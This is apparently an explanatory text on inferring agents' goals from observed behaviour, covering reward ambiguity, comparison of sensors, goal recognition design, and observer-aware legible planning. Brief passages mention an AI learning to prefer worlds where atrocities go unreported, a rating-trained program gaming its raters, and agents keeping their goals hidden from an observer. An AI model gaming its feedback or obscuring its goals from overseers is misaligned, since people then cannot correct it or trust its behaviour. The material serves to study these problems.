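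This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose the agent values one end at 1 and the other at −1, and a helper who doesn't know which it prefers can take it to either. Choosing an end risks a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other rule guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes the helper's loss at least half the largest possible.

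Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They then construct three pairs that reproduce any policy:

- The agent wants nothing and just follows $\pi$.
- The agent wants to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes at each moment, and always succeeds.
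- The agent wants to avoid doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and always makes the worst choice.

A short addition can turn a program for any compatible pair into a program for one of these three. The addition runs the original pair to obtain $\pi$, then builds the new pair from $\pi$. In any reasonable programming language, all three are therefore nearly as short as the shortest explanation. Reversing an explanation also takes only a short addition. If $\rho$ and $R$ produce the policy, so do $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying $\rho$.

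The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than these. They point out that a full account of human bias needs many details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and within one person, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating human goals from human errors.

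These points do not establish the conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated, so a reasonable explanation can be long and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. It can also contain more information than the policy without needing a longer program, just as a short program that generates a table contains a rule that doesn't appear in the table. If the reasonable explanation were 20 bits shorter than each of the three artificial ones, a prior that halves with every extra bit would favour it over each of them by about a million to 1.

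A more sweeping reply is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and although one could also write a "law" that merely lists every event, few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But a physicist who only wants to predict events can often ignore how an explanation is split between laws and initial conditions, while someone who wants to know an agent's goals needs the split between planner and reward. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might not contain that split.

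The reversed explanation is the hardest to exclude by simplicity. If it is only two bits longer than the original, the prior makes the original just four times as likely, which leaves a 20% chance that the agent wants the opposite of what it seems to want. In the corridor, the two versions seem equally simple. The observer excludes the reversed one by assuming that agents move towards their goals more often than away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they express beliefs about which rewards are more likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply those beliefs. The two researchers have shown that an observer needs some assumption about the planner beyond a rough preference for simplicity. Whether a strict preference for the shortest program would be enough remains open.

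### Preferences about hidden things

Even a perfectly rational agent can leave the observer unsure what its preferences are about. Suppose a donor values a distant family being fed at 10, and giving money costs her 4. She believes the family will eat with probability 0.9 if she gives and 0.3 if she doesn't. Giving is worth 9 − 4 = 5 to her, and not giving is worth 3, so she gives. A second donor cares nothing about the family but also gives, because she values the act of giving at 5 and not giving at 3.

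This rewriting works for any preferences about hidden variables. Let $u$ be the agent's utility, which can depend on anything in the world, and let $o$ and $a$ stand for everything the agent will observe and do. Define

$$u'(o,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u \mid o,a\big],$$

where the average uses the agent's own beliefs about whatever it can't see. For any plan, the expected value of $u'$ equals the expected value of $u$, because averaging over the hidden variables first and the visible ones afterwards gives the same total. An agent with either utility ranks all plans in the same order.

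Showing the two donors new evidence doesn't help an observer tell them apart. If the first donor reads a convincing report that the charity is a fraud, she stops giving. The second donor also stops, because the rewritten utility assigns a low value to giving after reading such a report. The rewritten utility may be very clumsy, because it needs a value for every possible history of observations and actions. An observer might reject it for being clumsy, but not because of anything the agent did.

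*The Pointers Problem*, an essay about what human values refer to, notes that people care about things their choices never affect. A person may want strangers on an unreachable island to be happy. Her concern for them, however strong, changes the value of all her options by the same amount, so her choices can't reveal it.

The difference matters when someone who knows more than the agent acts on its behalf. A helper who adopted the donor's rewritten utility would be satisfied with forged reports that the family was well fed. In a similar example from *The Pointers Problem*, an AI system asks a person to rank pictures of possible worlds. The person gives low ranks to pictures that show mass graves but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may then learn to prefer worlds where atrocities stay out of the news.

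### A missing coordinate

A poor view can hide differences that a perfect view would quickly reveal. Suppose the observer of the eleven-by-eleven grid again has only the column camera and the motion detector. The agent starts in row 6, column 2. It wants either a blue object in row 9, column 8, or a pink one in row 3, column 8. The grid has no other objects, and the walls above row 6 mirror those below it.

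To show that the two goals are indistinguishable, turn the grid upside down. Each row $r$ becomes row $12-r$, "up" becomes "down", and the blue object's position becomes the pink one's. Distances to the goal stay the same, so a noisily rational agent heading for blue takes each action with the same probability as one heading for pink takes the mirrored action in the mirrored cell. Every trajectory $\tau$ therefore has a mirror image $m(\tau)$ that is exactly as probable under the other goal. The columns and the "moved" or "stayed" reports are the same for both, which gives

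$$P(o\mid\text{blue})=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\text{blue})\,P(o\mid\tau)=\sum_\tau P(m(\tau)\mid\text{pink})\,P(o\mid m(\tau))=P(o\mid\text{pink}).$$

The ambiguity depends on the symmetry. If the pink object were in row 7, an agent taking the shortest route would reach it in seven steps, compared with nine for the blue one, and an observer who timed the agent could tell which one it was seeking. A wall in only the upper half of the grid could also reveal the goal by forcing a sideways detour.

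An observer with less information about time can distinguish fewer goals. Suppose the observer has no clock and receives a signal only when the agent enters a new column. In a grid without walls, an agent taking a shortest route to any object in column 8 produces the sequence 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, so the observer cannot tell which of the eleven possible heights the object is at.

### The agent's errors and the sensor's errors

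In the original corridor, the observer sees no positions after the start and has only noisy reports. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent steps towards its goal and $q$ the probability that a report is correct. If the goal is R, a report is "right" when both are correct or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{"right"}\mid R)=pq+(1-p)(1-q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1+(2p-1)(2q-1)\big].$$

For goal L, the plus sign before the product becomes a minus. Reports at different steps are independent, so for a trace with $k$ "right" reports out of $n$,

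$$P(\text{trace}\mid R)=\left(\frac{1+m}{2}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-m}{2}\right)^{n-k},\qquad m=(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

The numbers $p$ and $q$ affect the data only through $m$. With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.8$, $m$ is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Swapping the two numbers gives 0.6 × 0.8, which is also 0.48. No number of reports can show whether the agent or the sensor makes more mistakes. Each of these hypotheses predicts 74% "right" reports:

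| Goal | Steps towards the goal ($p$) | Correct reports ($q$) |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R | 0.74 | 1 |
| L | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| L | 0.9 | 0.2 |

An observer who assumes that both $p$ and $q$ are above 1/2 can exclude the last two rows and so identify the goal. Without that assumption, even the goal remains ambiguous, because the agent may usually act against its goal or the sensor may usually be wrong.

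Given that assumption, the reports still imply that both probabilities are at least 0.74, since neither can exceed 1. If the same sensor later observes a more reliable agent and 79% of its reports are "right", then $q$ must be at least 0.79.

Seeing the true positions as well breaks the tie. The observer can now compare each report with the step that produced it:

| True step and report, if the goal is R | $p=0.9$, $q=0.8$ | $p=0.8$, $q=0.9$ |
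|---|---|---|
| right, reported "right" | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| right, reported "left" | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| left, reported "left" | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| left, reported "right" | 0.02 | 0.02 |

About 57 steps are enough, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the correct pair.

An observer who sees only positions could not tell why the agent sometimes steps away from its goal. The agent might be slipping 10% of the time, or it might be responding to something the observer can't see, like the doctors whose records omitted blood pressure. Suppose it deliberately steps back whenever it feels a draught, which happens on a random 10% of steps. If the observer can't detect draughts, the two explanations give every trace the same probability.

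### When ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer to the observer's question. The same pair of hypotheses can therefore be harmless for one purpose and not for another. For the two pairs of error rates in the corridor, the answers are:

| Question | $p=0.9$, $q=0.8$ | $p=0.8$, $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of R after two "right" reports | 0.89 | 0.89 |
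| Probability of another "right" report, if the goal is R | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Average position after 100 steps, if the goal is R | cell 80 | cell 60 |
| Share of "right" reports from a perfect sensor, if the goal is R | 90% | 80% |

An observer who only wants to know the goal can ignore the tie, but one who has to meet the agent after 100 steps can't. In the grid, someone predicting when the agent will reach column 8 doesn't need to know which of the mirror-image goals it has, but someone guarding the blue object does.

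Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change what an optimal agent does in any environment, so an observer can predict one such agent without knowing the scale of its reward. The scale matters when the observer wants to compare how strongly two agents want the same thing, because their behaviour doesn't provide a common unit. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also leaves the predicted actions unchanged, but a helper who chose the wrong pair would work against the agent.

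An observer should therefore list the hypotheses that still fit the observations equally well and work out what each implies for the decision. If those implications differ, more traces of the same kind won't help, and the observer needs a different view of the agent, a different environment or an explicit assumption.

### Motivations and character types

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule measured how well a character's motivation and "belief system" could be recovered from its behaviour. They prompted the language model Llama 3.1-8B to play characters in a text-based dungeon laid out as a grid, giving each character one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems. They then trained neural networks to recover both labels from the record of each game.

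| Label | Chance | Recurrent networks | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation (4 types) | 25% | 98–100% | not needed |
| "Belief system" (9 types) | 11.1% | at most 24% | 34.0% |

The "belief systems" are the nine moral alignments from *Dungeons & Dragons*, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil", which the researchers assigned in the prompt. The transformer identified chaotic evil characters 59.4% of the time but lawful neutral ones only 23.2%. Starace and Soule suggest that harmful acts are distinctive, whereas a character might help someone out of kindness, duty or a wish to keep the balance.

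This explanation is plausible, but the labels may also have had little effect on the model's play. The researchers kept only games that scored at least 0.7 for consistency with the assigned character. Yet one of their examples of high consistency, with a score of 0.9, is a game in which a chaotic evil character reports a prison warden's abuse to the authorities. If the model often played evil characters this way, the record would contain little evidence of the label for any method to find.

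The networks' near-perfect result for motivations also relied on the characters' questions, not just their actions. Some of these questions, such as what a sceptre was worth, made the motivation nearly explicit.

The 34% figure is not a limit on what behaviour can reveal. It is three times chance, which shows that the nine labels are at least partly distinguishable. The 24% reached by recurrent networks also looked like a limit until the transformer exceeded it. Starace and Soule acknowledge that they can't tell whether the remaining information is absent from the behaviour or their networks failed to extract it.

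The networks did worse on games played by three other language models, with 11% to 22% accuracy for alignments and 59% to 64% for motivations. Starace and Soule describe all three alignment results as at chance, but the 16% and 21.5% scores, each from 1,080 games, are too high for that. They did not retrain the networks for the new models, so these results show how poorly a recogniser trained on one agent can transfer to another, not how much the other models' behaviour reveals about their alignments and motivations.

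## Choosing a more informative view

Better sensors, a rearranged building or a mobile camera can give an observer a more informative view, but each costs money, so it is useful to compare the possible views before paying for one.

### Blackwell's comparison

View A is at least as good as view B for every decision if the observer can turn A's output into B's by merging outcomes or adding random errors, a process called *garbling*. This holds because an observer with A can garble its output and do whatever they would have done with B.

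Kosenko (2021) writes this relation as $B=\Gamma A$. Each column of $A$ or $B$ gives the probabilities of the observations under one goal, and $\Gamma$ gives the probability of turning each observation from A into each observation from B. Let A be the exact position of the corridor agent after two steps, and let B be a camera that reports only "right of the start" or "not". With the two-step probabilities from earlier,

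$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.81&0.01\\0.19&0.99\end{pmatrix}}_{B}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\Gamma}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.81&0.01\\0.18&0.18\\0.01&0.81\end{pmatrix}}_{A}.$$

The columns of $A$ and $B$ stand for goals R and L, and the rows of $A$ stand for cells 2, 0 and −2. The matrix $\Gamma$ merges cells 0 and −2 into "not".

The converse is much harder to prove. David Blackwell showed that if A is at least as good as B for every possible decision, then some garbling turns A into B. He compared views in this way in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and extended the result beyond finite numbers of outcomes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). An observer can therefore look for a suitable $\Gamma$ instead of checking every possible decision.

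The garbling doesn't have to reconstruct what happened. For example, an observer who knows the agent's position after two steps can imitate an exact view of the first step by answering "right" at cell 2, "left" at cell −2, and tossing a coin at cell 0. Under goal R, the answer is "right" with probability 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, the same probability that the first step is to the right. The position is therefore at least as good as the first step for any decision about the goal, though not for finding out which way the agent stepped first.

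Many pairs of views can't be ranked. Suppose a second camera reports only "left of the start" or "not". For two hypotheses, Blackwell compares views by two error rates. With the first camera, an observer who guesses R after "right" and L otherwise is wrong about 1% of agents heading left and 19% of those heading right. The second camera reverses these rates, so neither camera is better on both. A guard who must be 95% sure of R before locking the right-hand door should choose the first camera, because a report of "right" raises the probability of R to 0.988, while the second camera never raises it above 0.84. A guard at the left-hand door should choose the second camera.

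### Information about the goal

An observer can still rank such views by how much they reduce uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*,

$$H(G)=-\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g),$$

which is 1 bit for two equally likely goals and 0 when the observer is certain. The *mutual information* between the goal and the observation is the expected fall in entropy:

$$I(G;O)=H(G)-\sum_o P(o)\,H(G\mid o).$$

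Seeing the agent at cell 2 or −2 gives one goal a probability of 0.988, which leaves an entropy of 0.095 bits, while seeing it at cell 0 leaves the full bit. The exact position therefore carries

$$1-(0.82\times0.095+0.18\times1)\approx0.742\text{ bits}.$$

The first camera reports "right" with probability 0.41, again leaving 0.095 bits. It reports "not" with probability 0.59, which lowers the probability of R to 0.161 and leaves 0.637 bits. It therefore carries

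$$1-(0.41\times0.095+0.59\times0.637)\approx0.585\text{ bits}.$$

Processing an observation cannot increase its mutual information with the goal. This is the *data-processing inequality*, and the camera's lower figure illustrates it. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* derives it from a more general result, that a view reduces expected uncertainty at least as much as a garbled version of it does, under any concave measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. Software that sharpens a blurred recording may make the evidence easier to use, but it can't recover information about the goal that the recording lost. If the software seems to do so, it is using outside knowledge, which belongs in the prior or the model of the agent.

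A view that provides more bits of information does not always lead to better decisions. The table first covers the case where the observer has to guess the goal. In the last column, the observer may instead wait, which scores 0, while acting on the right goal scores 1 and acting on the wrong one scores −10.

| View | Bits about the goal | Correct guesses | Average score if waiting is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
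| First step, seen exactly | 0.531 | 90% | 0 |
| First camera, after two steps | 0.585 | 90% | 0.36 |
| Exact position after two steps | 0.742 | 90% | 0.71 |

All three views lead to the same number of correct guesses, so the extra information doesn't help an observer who must always guess. It matters when the observer can wait for a clear case. But the first camera can be worse than seeing the exact first step, even though it carries more information. An observer who needs to be 85% sure of L can act after seeing a left-step, which gives L a probability of 0.9, but the first camera never raises the probability of L above 0.84.

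### How many observations are needed

Observers often have to choose between a few accurate readings and many poor ones. With equal priors, the best guess after $n$ observations is wrong with probability

$$P(\text{error})=\tfrac12\sum_{o}\min\big(P(o\mid R),P(o\mid L)\big)\le\tfrac12\,\rho^n,\qquad \rho=\sum_x\sqrt{P(x\mid R)\,P(x\mid L)}.$$

Here $o$ runs over whole traces and $x$ over single observations. The inequality holds because the smaller of two nonnegative numbers is at most the square root of their product, and the power of $n$ appears because the steps are independent. In the corridor, the two goals are mirror images, and the actual error also shrinks at the exponential rate set by $\rho$.

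For exact views of the agent's steps, $\rho=2\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.6$. For reports that are 80% reliable, $\rho=2\sqrt{0.74\times0.26}\approx0.877$. The number $m$ of noisy reports that does the work of one exact report satisfies $0.877^m=0.6$, so

$$m=\frac{\ln 0.6}{\ln 0.877}\approx3.9.$$

This ratio of noisy to exact reports describes long runs, but it is roughly right for short ones too. After five exact reports, the observer guesses wrong 0.86% of the time. It takes 21 noisy reports, or 4.2 times as many, to reach 0.88%.

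The rate may seem high, since two noisy reports that agree are nearly as strong as one exact step, but reports often conflict.

The calculation assumes that each report describes a new step and that the sensor's errors are independent. An exact view of one step provides only 0.531 bits about the goal, because the agent sometimes steps the wrong way. By the data-processing inequality, pointing more sensors at the same step cannot raise the total above that limit. Once a step is clearly visible, the observer can learn more from this agent's movements only by watching more steps.

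### Placing sensors

A sensor that the agent often triggers may still reveal nothing about the agent's goal. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2025) describes an observer who can place one monitor in a room with two possible destinations. A cell on the best route to both is a poor choice, even though the agent will almost certainly pass through it. A cell on the route to only one destination is much better, because not detecting the agent there is evidence that it is heading for the other.

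In the corridor, a detector that checks cell 0 after two steps gives no information about the goal, while the same detector at cell 2 gives 0.585 bits. A single exact view of the agent's position gives 0.531 bits after one step, 0.742 after two and 0.862 after three, because a later position reflects more of the agent's choices. An observer who can look only once should therefore wait as long as the decision allows.

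Sensors should be chosen as a set because their information can overlap. The "left" and "right" cameras each carry 0.585 bits on their own. Together they reveal the exact position after two steps, which carries 0.742 bits, so the second camera adds only 0.157 bits to the first.

### Goal recognition design

Changing the environment can make agents reveal their goals sooner. Amin and Singh's work shows that it can also resolve ambiguities that no sensor could resolve in the original environment. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) introduced a way to choose such changes. They measure an environment by its *worst-case distinctiveness* (WCD), the most steps an agent can take without revealing its goal, so a lower value is better.

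In one example, passengers enter a simplified airport hall at one side and walk to either the domestic or the international gates. A passenger taking a shortest route can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the WCD is 4. One well-placed barrier forces passengers to turn immediately, which reduces the WCD to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either set of gates.

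The 2014 version assumes that agents take optimal routes, that actions have deterministic results, and that the observer sees every action. Under these assumptions, a trace longer than the WCD fits at most one goal. To calculate the WCD for two goals, Keren and colleagues imagine two agents, one for each goal, who get a small discount for every step they take together. The discount is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so an ordinary planner keeps both agents on optimal routes but separates them as late as possible. The number of steps before they separate is the WCD. With more than two goals, the method repeats this for each pair and takes the largest result.

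*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) relaxes two of the assumptions. If passengers may take up to two more steps than necessary, the WCD of the original hall rises to 6. The single barrier no longer helps, but three barriers reduce the WCD to 0.

The observer's view may also be incomplete. Each action can now produce any of a set of reports, including no report at all. The definition becomes

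$$\text{WCD}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{nd}}C(\pi),$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the cost of the partial route $\pi$, and $\Pi_{nd}$ contains every partial route that could produce a trace compatible with more than one goal. In the airport with one barrier, missing sensors near the entrance let a passenger take one step unrecognised. Adding a sensor beside the entrance reduces the WCD to 0 again.

Sensors and changes to the environment can work together. In another example, an observer can hear that a robot arm is moving blocks, but not which blocks. The observer can only count the moves, and the WCD is 3. A sensor on one block reduces it to 1. If the arm's gripper also starts closed and can only open wider, the arm must lift the blocks in a particular order, and its first move reveals the goal.

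Keren and colleagues prove that refining a sensor never raises the WCD. In their grid-navigation problems, the average WCD for optimal agents was 10.1 with full observation and 13.9 when some actions were invisible. It rose to 14.9 when different actions could also produce the same report, and to 15.9 when the reports were noisy as well. They then allowed up to four changes per problem, none of which could make the cheapest plan for any goal more expensive. These are some of the results with invisible actions:

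| Problem type | Average WCD before | Average reduction from removing actions | Average reduction from adding sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 13.9 | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| Stacking blocks | 9.5 | 1.11 | 1.82 |
| Intrusion detection | 3.5 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Moving around a campus | 2.3 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Sensors helped at least as much as removing actions in each of these, and in intrusion detection only sensors helped. But most of the ambiguity in the grids remained, and even perfect sensors could only have reduced the average WCD there to 10.1, the value with full observation. The exact sizes of these effects may be unreliable, because the figures for another problem type, logistics, are inconsistent. Its average WCD with full observation is 0 before any changes, yet removing actions supposedly reduces it by 1.34.

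WCD suits an observer who needs a guarantee, but it ignores probabilities, so it is a poor guide when sensors make random errors. Suppose the corridor agent always steps towards its goal but the sensor still reverses 20% of reports. Every sequence of reports is then possible under both goals, so the WCD is the full length of the corridor. Yet after 21 reports, the observer would guess wrong less than one time in a thousand. Mutual information or the expected error rate would be more useful here.

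Later work has replaced some of the assumptions about the agent. Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), in *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, use an expected number of actions when actions have random results. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) trains a model to predict the WCD from the environment and a model of the agent's behaviour, which need not be optimal. A second algorithm then uses those predictions to improve the environment. In tests with human participants, the resulting environments made people's goals easier to recognise. The same tools can also help keep goals private, and *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes measures for environments that do this.

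### Letting the observer act

A robot helping someone at home can move to get a better view, but it may have other work to do. Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, treat this trade-off as a planning problem for the observer. The state in their POMDP combines the observer's situation, the other agent's situation and that agent's goal. The observer can work on its own task, look at the other agent, or act on a guess about the goal.

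In one test, the agent walks to one of 21 doors in a corridor and waits for the observer to open it remotely. Opening the correct door once the agent is there earns 100, and a mistake costs 100. The observer earns 10 for each step spent working and pays 2 for each look. A look therefore really costs 12, including the lost work. In the other test, the agent visits four stations on a map in an order that the observer doesn't know, and the observer has to walk over to help at the last one. These were the average scores over 1,000 runs:

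| Observer | Corridor | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Only recognises the goal | 68.1 | 53.3 |
| Only works | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Does both | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Does both, with free observations throughout | 223.1 | 104.6 |

In the corridor, the observer that did both began by working, because early looks reveal little about which door the agent will choose. After a few steps it looked, then either opened a door or went back to work. It earned 92% of the score possible with free observations. The tests were easy in other respects, since the agent followed a known rule and every look was accurate. The solver failed on versions with more than about 6,000 states.

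Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues study an observer whose only task is to recognise the agent's goal. The observation function $f_{obs}(u,s,o)$ gives the probability of observation $o$ when the observer is in state $u$ and the agent is in state $s$, so the observer can change what it is likely to see by moving. The observer tracks the agent with a version of the exact update described earlier.

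Ideally, the observer would earn a reward equal to $b(g^*)$, the probability it assigns to the true goal $g^*$. But it can't calculate this while it is choosing where to go, because it doesn't know which goal is true. It can only average over the possibilities, using its own probabilities:

$$R=\sum_g \underbrace{b(g)}_{\substack{\text{chance that}\\ g\text{ is true}}}\times\underbrace{b(g)}_{\substack{\text{reward if}\\ g\text{ is true}}}=\sum_g b(g)^2.$$

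Each probability appears twice, so the reward is the sum of the squared probabilities. With two goals, the reward is 0.5 when they are equally likely and 0.82 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. For the two-step corridor, the expected reward is 0.89 with the exact position and 0.83 with the first camera.

This reward works only if the observer is well calibrated. An observer that wrongly treats the corridor's noisy reports as exact will value one report at 0.82, the same as an exact view of a step, although the correct value is 0.62. It would then see no reason to get a better sensor. More generally, an observer with a wrong model can earn nearly the full reward by becoming certain of the wrong goal.

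The experiments took place in grids with walls, three candidate goals, and an observer that could see only a five-by-five area in front of it. Each agent followed a private map of costs, so its routes could look inefficient to the observer. A run counted as a success if the observer ended with a probability above 0.5 for the true goal. There were 50 runs per setting:

| Observer | Small grid, starting near | Small grid, starting far | Large grid, starting near | Large grid, starting far |
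|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random, ignores blanks | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for and follows the agent, ignores blanks | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Moves towards the agent's most likely position, uses blanks | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Plans ahead, uses blanks | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The random observer can do worse than one in three because an observer that never sees the agent gives each goal a probability of 1/3, which counts as a failure. Treating blanks ("not seen") as evidence made a large difference. Given the same observations, the inference method that did this outperformed the other in every setting.

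Planning ahead brought less benefit. In the large grid, the planner led by only three runs out of 50 when it started near the agent and trailed by 15 when it started far away. It looked only about four steps ahead on average in the large grids, which was often too few to find the agent. But it needs no special rule for chasing agents around a grid, so it could be applied to other kinds of problem. None of these observers was penalized for moving or looking, so the results don't show whether the extra recognition would justify the moving and looking it requires.

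### Incentives

An observer may also be able to offer agents rewards that make different types behave differently, but a poorly chosen reward can make the types harder to tell apart. Suppose an observer of the corridor offers everyone a reward of 2.2 for each step to the right. Under the reward model used earlier, agents heading right would step right 98.8% of the time instead of 90%. But the reward cancels the other agents' preference for the left, so they would step right 50% of the time instead of 10%. An exact view of one step would then give only 0.27 bits about the agent's type, down from 0.53.

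Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, search for payments that help. A "leader" offers the same extra rewards to every agent, but agents of different types respond differently because they have different rewards or abilities. The leader chooses the payments $x$ to minimise

$$H(T\mid O)+\lambda\,h(x),$$

where $T$ is the agent's type, $O$ is the trace, $h(x)$ is the cost of the payments and $\lambda$ sets how much that cost matters. The algorithm predicts each type's response, calculates how a small change in each payment would affect the total, and adjusts the payments step by step. It may settle on a set of payments that is only locally the best.

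In the main experiment, agents moved around a ten-by-ten grid with red and yellow targets. The leader saw them only through 12 range sensors, each of which failed to detect an agent in its area 5% of the time. The five equally likely agent types differed in how often they slipped sideways, how much they valued each colour and the penalty they received for each step. The leader could offer payments for actions in 20 randomly chosen cells.

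| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining uncertainty about the type | 2.05 bits | 0.87 bits |
| Correct identifications | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Total of all payments on offer | 0 | 5.26 |

The uncertainty before any observation was 2.32 bits, so the payments raised the information in a trace from about 0.28 to 1.46 bits. Random guessing would identify 20% of agents correctly. The 57.1% accuracy is probably lower than the leader could achieve, because the test drew each guess at random from the posterior instead of choosing the most probable type.

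The figure of 5.26 is the sum of all the payments on offer, but what the leader would spend depends on how often agents collect each one. Wei and colleagues compared the chosen payments only with no payments, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement a simpler scheme with the same total would bring. Their method also requires the leader to know the rewards and abilities of every possible type of agent, and it assumes that agents respond to the payments without caring whether the leader identifies them.

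## Agents that take the observer into account

The methods so far assume that the agent doesn't care what the observer concludes, but many agents do. A driver may brake early so that a pedestrian knows the car will stop, and a program that learns from people's ratings has an incentive to do whatever they rate highly. An agent may also act to keep its goal unclear. In each case the agent's behaviour depends on the observer, so the policy in the exact update, $\pi_g(a \mid s)$, is wrong.

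### Behaviour and interpretation

Suppose the observer sees one step in the corridor exactly. As before, a step towards the goal is worth 2 more to the agent than a step away, and $\beta = 1.1$, so an agent that ignores the observer steps towards its goal 90% of the time. Now suppose the agent also gains $w$ times the probability that the observer assigns to its true goal. If the observer assumes that agents step towards their goals with probability $p$, a step towards the goal earns the agent $wp$ and a step away earns it $w(1-p)$. Its actual probability of stepping towards the goal is then

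$$p' = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-1.1\,[\,2 + w(2p-1)\,]\big)}.$$

With $w = 1$, if the observer assumes that agents step towards their goals 90% of the time, the agents actually do so 95.6% of the time. If the observer notices and assumes 95.6% instead, the actual rate rises to 96.1%, where it settles. The observer's assumption matches the agents' behaviour only at that point. An observer who kept assuming 90% would be underconfident.

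There can be more than one such point. With $w = 6$, the calculation can settle above 0.999 or at about 0.015, depending on where it starts. At 0.015, agents almost always take their first step away from their goals, and an observer who expects this infers their goals correctly. The agents' goals alone don't determine which of the two conventions holds.

### Planning with a simulated observer

Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (2021), describe the general problem as an *interactive POMDP*, in which each party has beliefs about the other, including what the other believes about it. Such problems are very hard to solve. Their simpler model, the *observer-aware Markov decision process*, assumes that the observer only watches and forms beliefs by a fixed rule that the agent knows. The agent's reward can depend on the observer's beliefs,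 whereas in a POMDP the beliefs are the agent's own.

Rewarding an agent when the observer assigns a high probability to its true goal produces *legible* behaviour, which makes the goal easier to infer. In one maze, the agent wants to reach A, but the observer initially considers A and B equally likely goals. Under the policy the observer assumes, the probability of a first step south is about 0.08 if the agent is heading for A and 0.05 if it is heading for B. Seeing that step raises the observer's probability for A from 0.5 to about 0.62, so the legible agent takes it even though it is a detour.

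A detour can also make the agent look aimless. When Miura and Zilberstein added a randomly moving agent to the observer's list of possibilities and penalised the real agent for resembling it, the detour became shorter.

Miura and Zilberstein later extended the idea in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* by letting the agent send messages as well as act. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also extends it, defining the most legible plan as the one that brings the observer's inferred probabilities for the goals closest to the true ones.

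### Observers with partial views

The 2021 model assumes that the observer sees everything. Lepers and colleagues removed this assumption in 2025. Their model is the tuple

$$\big\langle (S, A, T, \gamma),\; (s_0, S_f),\; (\Psi, \phi),\; (\Omega, O),\; B,\; R_{AG} \big\rangle.$$

The states, actions, transitions and discount factor are as before, $s_0$ is the starting state and $S_f$ contains the states where the task ends. The target variable $\Psi$ is whatever the observer wants to work out, such as the goal or the next action, and $\phi$ gives its value for each transition. The observer receives observations from $\Omega$ according to the joint function $O$, and $B$ turns the history of observations into a belief. The agent's reward, $R_{AG}$, can depend on the observer's belief about the target.

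If each state includes the agent's goal, the observer's belief $b$ changes after an observation $o$ as follows:

$$b'(s') \propto \sum_a O(o \mid a, s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi_{OBS}(a \mid s)\,b(s).$$

This is the exact update again. The policy $\pi_{OBS}$ describes a noisily rational agent that ignores the observer, so the simulated observer doesn't account for the agent's attempts to influence its belief. In the corridor example, this corresponds to stopping after the first round, when the observer still assumes 0.90 and the agents have moved to 0.956.

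The agent has to know $b$ to plan, and $b$ depends on what the observer has seen. Lepers and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows every observation the observer receives. They consider this assumption most realistic when observations are deterministic, because the agent can then work them out from its own movements. If observations were random, an agent that did not know them would also need beliefs about the observer's beliefs.

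For legibility, the agent's reward falls as the distance grows between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal. With two goals, the distance is 0.71 when they seem equally likely and 0.14 when the true one has a probability of 0.9. A small penalty for each move keeps the agent from delaying forever. In a related test that rewarded predictable actions without such a penalty, the agent could walk into a wall indefinitely because the observer kept predicting the move correctly.

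One test used an open space with three possible goals, where the observer could see only a single row of cells. When the agent was heading for the left-hand goal, it entered the visible row at the far left, avoiding the middle. It then stepped out of view and back several times before going on to the goal. Disappearing there also helped the observer infer the goal, because an agent heading for another goal would probably have disappeared somewhere else.

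The legible policy scored −3.59 on the combined measure of legibility and movement cost, compared with −4.12 for the shortest route. Lepers and colleagues emphasise the comparison with another baseline, which scored −6.76, but that baseline also makes random mistakes. In another maze, they gave the observer only a 50% chance of seeing the agent in each visible cell, and the agent then chose a longer route with more visible cells.

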